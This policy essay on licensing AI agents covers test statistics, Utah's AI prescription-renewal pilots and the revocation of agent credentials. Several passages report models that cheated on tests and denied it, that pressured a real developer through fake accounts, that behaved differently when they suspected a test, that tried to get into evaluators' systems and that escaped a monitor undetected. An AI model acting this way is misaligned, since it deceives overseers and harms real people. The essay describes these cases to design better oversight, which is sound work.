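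An entry test could mislead a licensing authority because it measures how an agent behaves in tests, while the license allows it to do real work. If an agent misbehaved in 7% of test cases and 34% of real ones, the test would understate the problem almost fivefold. A longer test would estimate the 7% more precisely but wouldn't correct the understatement.

Even specialists can find a good test result hard to interpret. During a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

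Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. An operator might argue that its agent threatened a debtor only because it thought the debtor was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to reject that excuse. In reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation. An authority could adopt the same rule and count a serious failure against the agent even if its reasoning shows that it suspected a test.

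More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April, and newer models may be better at telling the difference. An agent with a routine job should be easier to test realistically than a general-purpose model, since the authority can base its test calls on recordings of real ones.

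Agents may also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI describes one task that was impossible because of a setup error, on which a model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from outside. A collection agent has far fewer ways to cheat, but the authority should still keep the answers out of its reach and check what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's own account.

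### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent's true rate of serious errors is *p*, its chance of making none in a test of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate of an agent that makes no serious errors in the test. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of that result.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Possible serious errors per 100,000 decisions |
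|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An authority that licenses an agent after 250 cases without a serious error has not ruled out 1,200 serious errors in the next 100,000 decisions, though the true rate may be much lower. The collection agent, with its 400 copies, would make 100,000 calls in two and a half days. A single serious error in the 250 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

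The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the agent's work. The authority must also define beforehand which errors count as serious, for example charging the wrong amount, revealing a debt to the wrong person or threatening arrest. Otherwise an operator could argue afterward that each failure was minor.

Retakes weaken the test by giving an unreliable agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. With ten attempts on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 57%. An operator could change one word of the prompt and apply again the same afternoon, so the authority should limit retakes or combine the results of all the attempts.

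Random cases also tend to miss faults that appear only in unusual situations. Suppose one debtor in 1,000 mentions having filed for bankruptcy, after which most collection calls have to stop. A random sample of 250 calls has only a 22% chance of including such a debtor. The authority could instead write 250 test calls in which the debtor mentions bankruptcy. If the agent handled them all correctly, its error rate on such calls would probably be below 1.2%, so bankruptcy calls would add at most about one serious error per 100,000 calls overall. Testers can do the same for any other situation they think of.

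### Comparing a new version with the old one

When the developer replaces the model, the authority wants to know whether the agent has become worse. Small differences are expensive to detect. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 cases for each version. With that many, a test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (its power) and would wrongly report a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time (its significance level). The standard formula is

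n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, large declines are much easier to find. Telling 1% from 3% takes only about 770 cases per version.

Many companies replace their models at least once a year. A small collection agency that makes 50 calls a day would need 154 days to complete 7,700 calls with a new version. If the developer released another model every four or five months, the agency would never finish one comparison before the next began. The agency with 400 copies makes 7,700 calls in under five hours, but it would struggle to find people to grade them. At ten minutes a call, grading the calls from both versions would take about 2,600 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a year.

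There are some ways to reduce the work:

- If regular checks have already established the old version's error rate accurately, only the new version needs new cases, about 3,500 of them.
- The agency can run both versions on the same simulated calls. If the new version repeats all of the old one's errors and adds some of its own, about 1,600 calls are enough. Real savings will usually be smaller, since language models don't make exactly the same mistakes each time.
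- Small agencies that use the same model can pool their results. A hundred of them would need to grade only 77 calls each, although the average could conceal one agency with badly written instructions.

No authority could detect every small decline in an agent's performance after every update. An authority can realistically set a limit on how large a decline it will accept, test quickly whether an update exceeds that limit, and use evidence gathered over months to detect smaller declines.

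### Four ways to test an agent

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Risk to real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Gaps in knowledge of the law and the product | Misuse of tools; poor conduct during a call | None |
| Simulated customers | Wrong charges, pressure on debtors, and rare situations that testers choose | Situations nobody thought of; conduct that changes in a simulation | None, if the tools cannot reach real accounts |
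| Supervised period | Errors with real people and real records | Errors that reviewers overlook; conduct that changes once the agent works alone | Low, if reviewers pay attention |
| Continuing sample of live work | Slow decline, effects of updates, and changes in connected systems | Very rare errors; harm that shows only outside the call records | The same as in ordinary work |

Simulated customers are the best test before licensing. A program can play thousands of debtors overnight, including angry, confused and dishonest ones, and the agent can use its tools on made-up accounts. The incident at AISI shows why the testers must seal off the simulation, since an agent that believes everyone is simulated can contact a real person. After licensing, the authority can also have human testers pose as debtors and call the agency's ordinary number, which would give the agent little reason to suspect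 a test.

During a supervised period, people approve each decision before it takes effect. Utah, for example, requires doctors to review an agent's early prescription renewals. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 250 decisions puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 2.4% instead of 1.2%. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, the authority could include some decisions it knows are wrong and count how many they stop.

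An agent may also behave better while someone is approving its work. A continuing sample largely avoids this problem if the authority picks the cases at random after the agent has finished them, because the agent cannot know which ones someone will read.

But a sample finds errors only after they have happened. If an update raised the agent's serious error rate to 1%, a reviewer who graded 100 random calls a day would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error within three days. By then, the agency's 400 copies would have made about 1,200 of them. Introducing each new version gradually would be safer. If the new version took 1% of calls at first, reviewers could grade all 400 of those calls each day and reach 3,000 in just over a week. At the same 1% error rate, only about 30 calls would have contained a serious error.

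Reviewers also need more than the agent's own logs. In its research, AISI instructed models to try to break out of a simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, up from less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complex steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

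A collection agent has a simpler job and less reason to hide anything. Still, the authority can compare the agent's records with evidence the agent doesn't control, such as bank statements, complaints and short interviews with debtors.

### Who should run the tests and pay for them

An operator should test its own agent constantly, but it has an interest in passing. An independent tester is better only if the operator cannot control the result. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. That speaks well of both sides, but a licensing test shouldn't depend on the applicant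 choosing not to use such a right.

The authority should write the test cases, keep them secret and make the final decision. It could hire independent testers to run the tests. It should choose the tester for each application, because operators would otherwise look for the most lenient one. The operator would pay a fee to the authority rather than directly to the tester.

Some tests also need the developer's help. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to counter evaluation awareness. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound, because an agent's answers alone may not reveal whether it recognized a test. An operator that rents its model cannot grant this access, but the authority could make it part of the shared test of each new model, at the developer's expense.

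Operators should pay for supervised periods and ongoing sampling, because the changes they choose to make determine how much checking is needed. The authority should select the samples and regrade part of them. If a grader costs $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on each call, grading 3,000 calls costs $20,000. A full comparison of two versions costs about $103,000, or $205,000 a year for an agency that changes models twice. By comparison, Minnesota currently charges a collection agency $500 for its license.

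For the agency that makes 40,000 calls a day, $205,000 a year comes to about 1.4 cents a call. The small agency with 50 calls a day would have to grade more calls than it makes in a year. If every operator had to meet the same testing requirement, only large ones could afford to use agents. The requirement should therefore grow with the number of decisions and the harm each could do, and small operators should be able to share tests. In return, a small operator could accept a daily limit on its agent's decisions, so that a fault the tests missed would affect fewer people.

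## Utah's permissions for single AI agents

The closest real case to an agent license comes from Utah, where an AI agent run by the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewal requests in January 2026. The state's permission covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. Much as a license would, it limits the agent to a list of drugs and requires a supervised period. But the state describes the permission as a temporary test, and the contract doesn't identify which software version it covers.

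### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to let companies try out AI products that state rules would otherwise block. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that relaxes a rule for one company. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For prescriptions, this is the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces licensing laws for doctors and other occupations.

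Doctronic and the two state bodies signed their contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, though it still has "draft" in its heading. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the Division not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practicing without a license, when the agent renews prescriptions as the contract describes. Each renewal carries the name of one of Doctronic's licensed doctors, and the Division also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

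That promise weakens the human accountability that the state emphasizes elsewhere. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that licensed professionals remain responsible for what an AI tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched." The standards may be the same, but the Division has agreed not to enforce them against a doctor whose only part in the agent's renewals is letting it use their name.

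Only the Division gives up legal remedies, so injured patients and other agencies keep theirs, and federal law still applies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on a federal decision that Utah doesn't control. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* describes a New England Journal of Medicine article by Gerke, Parikh and Cohen that questioned the pilot's legality and efficacy.

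In the contract, the state disclaims any endorsement or approval of the product, and Doctronic needs written consent even to mention the agreement in an advertisement. Minnesota's collection agencies, by contrast, display their licenses in their offices. Doctronic can't transfer its permission without the office's consent, and either party may end the agreement at any time for any reason. Under the statute, a company gains no "property right or license" by taking part.

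The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so more than two months of the term had passed before the agent went live. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the statute now allows two. The office writes in its FAQ that Doctronic's term runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that continuing would require a new decision, but it doesn't announce one.

### What Doctronic's agent may do

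Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The patient opens a free account, verifies their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the old pill bottle. The agent reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent hands the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

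Otherwise, the agent asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor for review. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose. The signed contract lets it renew 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control and blood thinners. It may not renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can misuse them. Doctors check its work in three phases:

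- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterward.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Even 250 cases without a serious error would be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. The office has since tightened the requirements for moving to the second phase. According to its FAQ, the agent used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The contract lists nine classes of drugs. If the groups match those classes, the first phase will require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions.

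This is an improvement, because 250 cases mostly involving blood pressure drugs would show little about blood thinners. But the count is of prescriptions, and Doctronic reports that many patients soon return for a second or third, so 250 of them may come from far fewer than 250 people.

The contract lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no passing score for any of them.

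### Updates that need no clear approval

The contract doesn't specify the agent's underlying model, the model's developer, a version number or the agent's written instructions. It describes the product only as a "multi-agent AI system" that follows medical guidelines. An inspector could tell whether the agent had renewed a drug that isn't on the list, but couldn't tell from the contract whether the agent had changed between January and June.

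The evidence in the contract has a similar weakness. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions for long-term conditions.

Changes to the proposal need written approval from the office's director. Adding a drug would clearly require it. But the proposal's "Continuous System Optimization" section lets Doctronic feed clinical outcomes back into the agent's training and regularly update its guidelines and safety settings. Since the state has already accepted that section, Doctronic could reasonably argue that retraining the agent doesn't change the proposal.

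If Doctronic replaced the model halfway through the second phase, the drug list and the review schedule would stay the same, and no clause clearly requires notice or a new test. The office might learn of the change from Doctronic's monthly reports, which must include technology assessments and the rate at which doctors agree with the agent. In the third phase, a decline in the agent's performance would be harder to detect. If the agent issued 1,000 renewals a month and an update raised its serious error rate to 1%, a monthly sample of 50 to 100 renewals would have about a 40% to 63% chance of including a serious error.

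Doctronic has already discussed such a change. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found some of its referrals too cautious. An agent that approves more renewals could make mistakes that the earlier version avoided by referring the case. A rule for material changes would require notice and a retest.

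Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law whom Utah lists as an adviser, warned in a commentary that once a customer has accepted an AI tool, its maker can change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes her term for this, "scope creep."

### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

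| Outcome | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Agent recommended renewal; the first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Agent recommended renewal, and both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| Agent referred the case, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| Agent referred the case, and the doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

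The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals.

Neither news report gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase, which was expected to cover 250 patients under the contract. If the agent had recommended 100 renewals, for example, a measured agreement rate of 91% would be consistent with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

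Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had collected, so if the agent failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor might not have known about it.

The review process behind the 97% figure also favored the AI. A second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so second opinions could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had reviewed every recommendation and had also objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 85%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, called the results "very reasonable" and gave the 97% figure but not the 91% approved by the first doctor.

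Some of the disagreement comes from differences among the doctors themselves. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the agent's recommendations were within the ordinary range of medical opinion in these cases. The agreement doesn't rule out a rare, dangerous mistake that both the agent and a hurried doctor would miss.

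The state's safety record is short but reasonably good. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the agent and its doctors no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

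### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the agent went live. It argued that each refill is a chance to check whether a drug still works, causes side effects or interacts with something new. Patients who skip this check, the board said, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

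The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two state bodies noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, that the board's role was advisory and that it should have acted in a public meeting. They didn't dispute that the board had learned of the pilot late, but wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch. They added that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it didn't address what would happen once doctors reviewed renewals only afterward.

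Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the board's medical argument. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. The memo argues that many ordinary refills are approved with no more information than this. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests quickly from a queue, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on their own records. The memo concedes that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the pilot's main focus.

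The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or provide a free video appointment. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them might lose access. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer these options and record why any patients decline them.

One of its arguments was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine lab tests. But the same memo proposed requiring lab results before the agent could renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. So the list evidently included drugs for which a doctor would want to see the record. The office has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

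The memo also described a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the denial and lifting the limit for claims over the agent's renewals. It could have found these terms before launch, because Doctronic had posted them publicly. Applicants now have to submit their customer agreement before the state signs.

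In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to support the board. It argued that agreement between doctors and the agent doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe to work alone. Reviewers may trust the software too much (automation bias) and agree with its mistakes. The College opposed letting the agent renew prescriptions without prior review until independent evidence shows that this is safe and effective. The objection is sound, although doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work. During the five months that produced the results, Doctronic's own staff could have approved a bad recommendation without anyone outside the company noticing.

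### Acne prescriptions and outside evaluators

Utah kept adding pilots during the dispute. Legion Health's agent renews long-term prescriptions for mental health drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the agent to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement rate of 91% would not meet either threshold.

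In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI's agent renews prescriptions, Expect Fitness provides pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health's agent writes first prescriptions for acne. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

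A first prescription is riskier than a renewal because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug. Nolla's permission is therefore narrower than Doctronic's. Nolla's agent may treat only adults with mild or moderate acne, with medicines applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer patients who are pregnant, are breastfeeding or have severe acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
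|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew long-term psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical drugs |
| Review before issue | One doctor | One doctor | Two independent doctors |
| Needed to advance | 250 prescriptions per drug group and the office's approval | More than 98% agreement on 250 requests | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stop in hundreds of cases |
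| Long-term review | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla has a lower passing score than Legion, although its job is riskier, possibly because doctors disagree more about how to treat a new patient than about whether to continue an existing drug. The rule against missed safety stops is more useful than the passing score because it separates serious failures from differences of opinion. Nolla must also report a severe injury or critical system failure within 24 hours. Its agent then loses its independence, and doctors again review every prescription.

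Other terms reflect lessons from Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months when customers can use the product, not when the parties sign. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires new applicants to complete eight steps, including two written proposals, a review by outside experts and a demonstration in which officials can try to make the product fail. The office now also expects companies to report publicly how often reviewers disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with each other.

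The state announced outside evaluators along with the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to the office's FAQ, technical auditing firms and academic health organizations will examine records of the agents' decisions and test their safeguards. Evaluators that the office has approved will also vet new proposals. Outside evaluation is the best answer so far to the complaint that Doctronic's doctors evaluated their own employer's product. How well it answers that complaint depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluator for each case, which the FAQ doesn't explain.

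### How close Utah comes to a license

| Part of a license | Doctronic's permission |
|---|---|
| Permission for work that is otherwise unlawful | Yes, but only through the Division's promise not to enforce state licensing law |
| Scope of practice | Detailed, with a published list of drugs |
| Entry test | Experts reviewed the proposal; the contract requires no test of the agent before launch |
| Supervised period | Yes, with a doctor's approval before each renewal |
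| Passing score | None in the contract |
| Manifest | None |
| Rule for changes | Written approval for changes to the proposal, but no clear rule for software updates |
| Insurance | None in the contract; the office now requires malpractice insurance or self-insurance |
| Reports and complaints | Monthly reports to the office; patients can complain to it |
| Withdrawal | At any time and for any reason |

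The strongest parts of Utah's permission are its definition of the agent's job and its plan for supervising the agent when it starts. Its greatest weakness is that Doctronic may change the agent after the supervised period. The state could fix this without turning the agreement into a license by requiring a manifest when the parties sign, notice before any change of model, and a return to full review by doctors if a new version fails its tests. Nolla's agent already returns to full review after a serious incident, so extending this to failed updates would be a small change.

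The office can end an agreement for any reason, which lets it act quickly and makes up for some gaps in the contract. But this gives a company little security, because a new director could end a well-run pilot. That may be tolerable for a test limited to three years, but a company would struggle to build a permanent business on such terms.

The office may soon want to stop negotiating separate contracts. Its slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals and list four possible long-term systems. One of them, "Physician Licensure," resembles what Bressman and colleagues proposed. It would combine training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state and continuing enforcement by the Division. Until the legislature chooses a system, the current program remains open to any field that Utah regulates, so a company with an AI insurance adjuster could apply for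 an agreement.

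## Suspending and revoking an agent's license

Utah can end an AI pilot at any time and for any reason, but a permanent license needs rules for taking it away. Those rules have to define what justifies a suspension (temporary) or a revocation (permanent) and give the operator a chance to object. An order to suspend or revoke a license also has to stop software that may be running in hundreds of copies. California has faced these problems with self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended one company's permits in 2023 and barred another company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

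### What should trigger an order

Suppose the collection agency now runs 500 copies of its agent, which together make 50,000 calls a day. The agent's license allows serious errors, such as threatening arrest, in at most one of every 1,000 calls. Graders review 100 random calls a day, and on Tuesday they find two serious errors.

Suspending the agent that afternoon would be premature. An agent exactly at the permitted rate would produce two or more serious errors in a day's sample about once every 216 days. A rule that suspended it each time would have an 82% chance of stopping it at least once in a year. Requiring three errors in a day's sample cuts that chance to about 5%, but the rule would then take about 13 days on average, instead of four, to catch an agent whose serious error rate had risen tenfold.

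The authority could instead respond to two errors by immediately grading 1,000 more calls and suspending the agent if five or more contain a serious error. This larger sample would clear an agent with the permitted error rate more than 99% of the time and catch the much worse one 97% of the time. At ten minutes a call and $40 an hour, the grading would take 21 people one working day and cost about $6,700.

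Other triggers need no statistics:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| An act that could do grave harm, such as charging cards without consent | Stop that function, or the whole agent, immediately |
| More errors than the license allows | Grade a larger sample, then restrict or suspend |
| The agent in use does not match its manifest | Return to the approved configuration; suspend if the operator cannot |
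| The operator hid or falsified safety information | Suspend; revoke if it did so deliberately |
| The bond, the insurance or the responsible official has lapsed | Set a short deadline, then suspend |
| A shared model has a fault | Restrict the affected task for every agent that uses the model |

The Cicero Institute's model bill would let the state discipline a company whose AI fell below the accepted standard of care or that had no current responsible official on file. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes withdrawing an agent's authority if the agent learns from new data without permission or makes unregistered copies of itself.

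### Acting before the hearing

On October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise met with officials the following day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. Cruise did not mention the second movement, which the DMV learned about from another agency. The DMV received the rest of the footage on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing on October 24, effective immediately. The DMV announced the suspension of the company's deployment permit the same day in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

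The DMV issued the order both because the car had behaved dangerously and because Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. An authority that licensed agents would depend even more on operators' honesty, because most of its evidence would come from their logs.

The crash happened under Cruise's deployment permit, but the DMV also stopped its driverless test cars because they might react the same way. It left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place. An agent authority should likewise check the operator's other licensed agents for the same fault, and may be able to let an agent continue under close human review.

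Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit, and a request would not pause the suspension. Times of San Diego reported that the company had five days to challenge the suspension. The two permits may have had different deadlines. An order that covers several licenses should set one deadline for all of them.

Suspending an agent's license before a hearing makes sense because software can repeat an error quickly. If the collection agent made serious errors in 1% of its calls, it would make 500 a day, or 30,000 if the authority had to wait 60 days for a hearing. But a mistaken suspension of that length could ruin a small agency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer's license after a horse failed a drug test. The US Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend first but required a prompt hearing afterward. For an agent, a hearing within ten days would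 be a reasonable target, because the logs already exist and the parties can rerun the disputed cases.

The official who issues an emergency order should not decide the appeal. Under the Cicero bill, the director of the licensing division would investigate and discipline companies, subject to the state's administrative hearing rules and court review. Any sanction would need written findings and substantial evidence. The bill doesn't provide for emergency suspension, so the director's power to act before a hearing would depend on the state's general administrative law. The bill would also prevent other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed AI service. A medical board that noticed a dangerous pattern could warn the director but could not stop the service.

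California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. A licensing law for agents could similarly let a pharmacy board halt renewals of one drug while the licensing authority decides what to do about the agent.

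### Restricting an agent instead of stopping it

The same California rules let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Waymo's cars had driven into active construction zones in May, and the DMV had imposed earlier restrictions. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents and resumed service later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

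Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It has long cited its overall record, which it puts at 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a good average can hide a repeated fault in one situation. A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety." The restriction addressed that hazard while still allowing rides on ordinary streets.

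The authority could issue a similar order if the collection agent charged debtors' cards without clear consent, removing its permission to take payments but letting it keep answering questions about bills. This works only if the authority can separate the faulty task from the rest, and an agent that invents facts about debts would probably do so in every kind of call.

### Withdrawing the agent's credential

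Most operators would shut down their agents when ordered to. If an operator is slow or dishonest, the authority needs another way to stop the agent, usually a credential. This is a small digital file, signed by the authority, that identifies the license, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry time.

To charge a card, the collection agent presents its credential to the card processor and uses a secret key to answer a fresh challenge, so someone who has copied only the credential file cannot use it. The processor checks the authority's signature, the expiry time and the permitted tasks, and looks up whether the authority has withdrawn the credential. Banks, pharmacies and phone networks could make the same checks.

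The authority can stop an agent by marking its credential as withdrawn on an online list, which takes effect as soon as others consult the list. It can also refuse to renew the credential and let it expire, which works even when a business checking the credential, such as a pharmacy, cannot reach the list. Until a revoked credential expires, someone who hasn't checked the list could still rely on it.

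For an agent that makes 50,000 calls a day, spread evenly, and errs seriously in 1% of them, the limits are:

| Time until others refuse the credential | Most calls after the order | Serious errors in those calls |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 18,250,000 | 182,500 |
| 7 days | 350,000 | 3,500 |
| 24 hours | 50,000 | 500 |
| 1 hour | About 2,100 | About 21 |
| 60 seconds | About 35 | Fewer than 1 |

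If orders arrive at random times, the average is half of each figure. But collectors call only during certain hours, so an agent that fits its 50,000 calls into a 12-hour day could make about 4,200 before a one-hour credential expires.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) suggests credentials that last 1 to 24 hours for agents with a single short task and up to 365 days for permanent ones. Under the proposal, anyone dealing with an agent should check its status at every interaction, and the issuer should update that status within 60 seconds of a revocation. Year-long credentials would be safe for a busy agent only if those checks happened every time. The proposal is a draft, not an adopted standard, and Sharif works for a security company.

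Short-lived credentials also make agents depend on the authority's server. With one-hour credentials, the agency's 500 copies would need 12,000 renewals a day. Computers can handle that easily, but if the server failed for more than an hour, every licensed agent in the state would stop. The authority could run a backup server and renew each credential well before it expired. It could also allow longer credentials for work that could do less damage, such as answering questions about a bill.

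### What happens if nobody has to check

The figures in the table apply only if someone refuses the agent once its credential is no longer valid. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry that would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. To protect privacy and reduce friction, businesses would decide how much to check and could even "ignore identity entirely." The registry could help investigators trace an agent after harm occurs, but it would do little to enforce a revocation.

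A debtor who answers the phone cannot inspect the calling agent's credential, and the phone company has a financial reason to let the call through because it earns money from it. If the phone company doesn't check the credential either, a revoked agent can make another 50,000 calls the next day, however short-lived its credential is.

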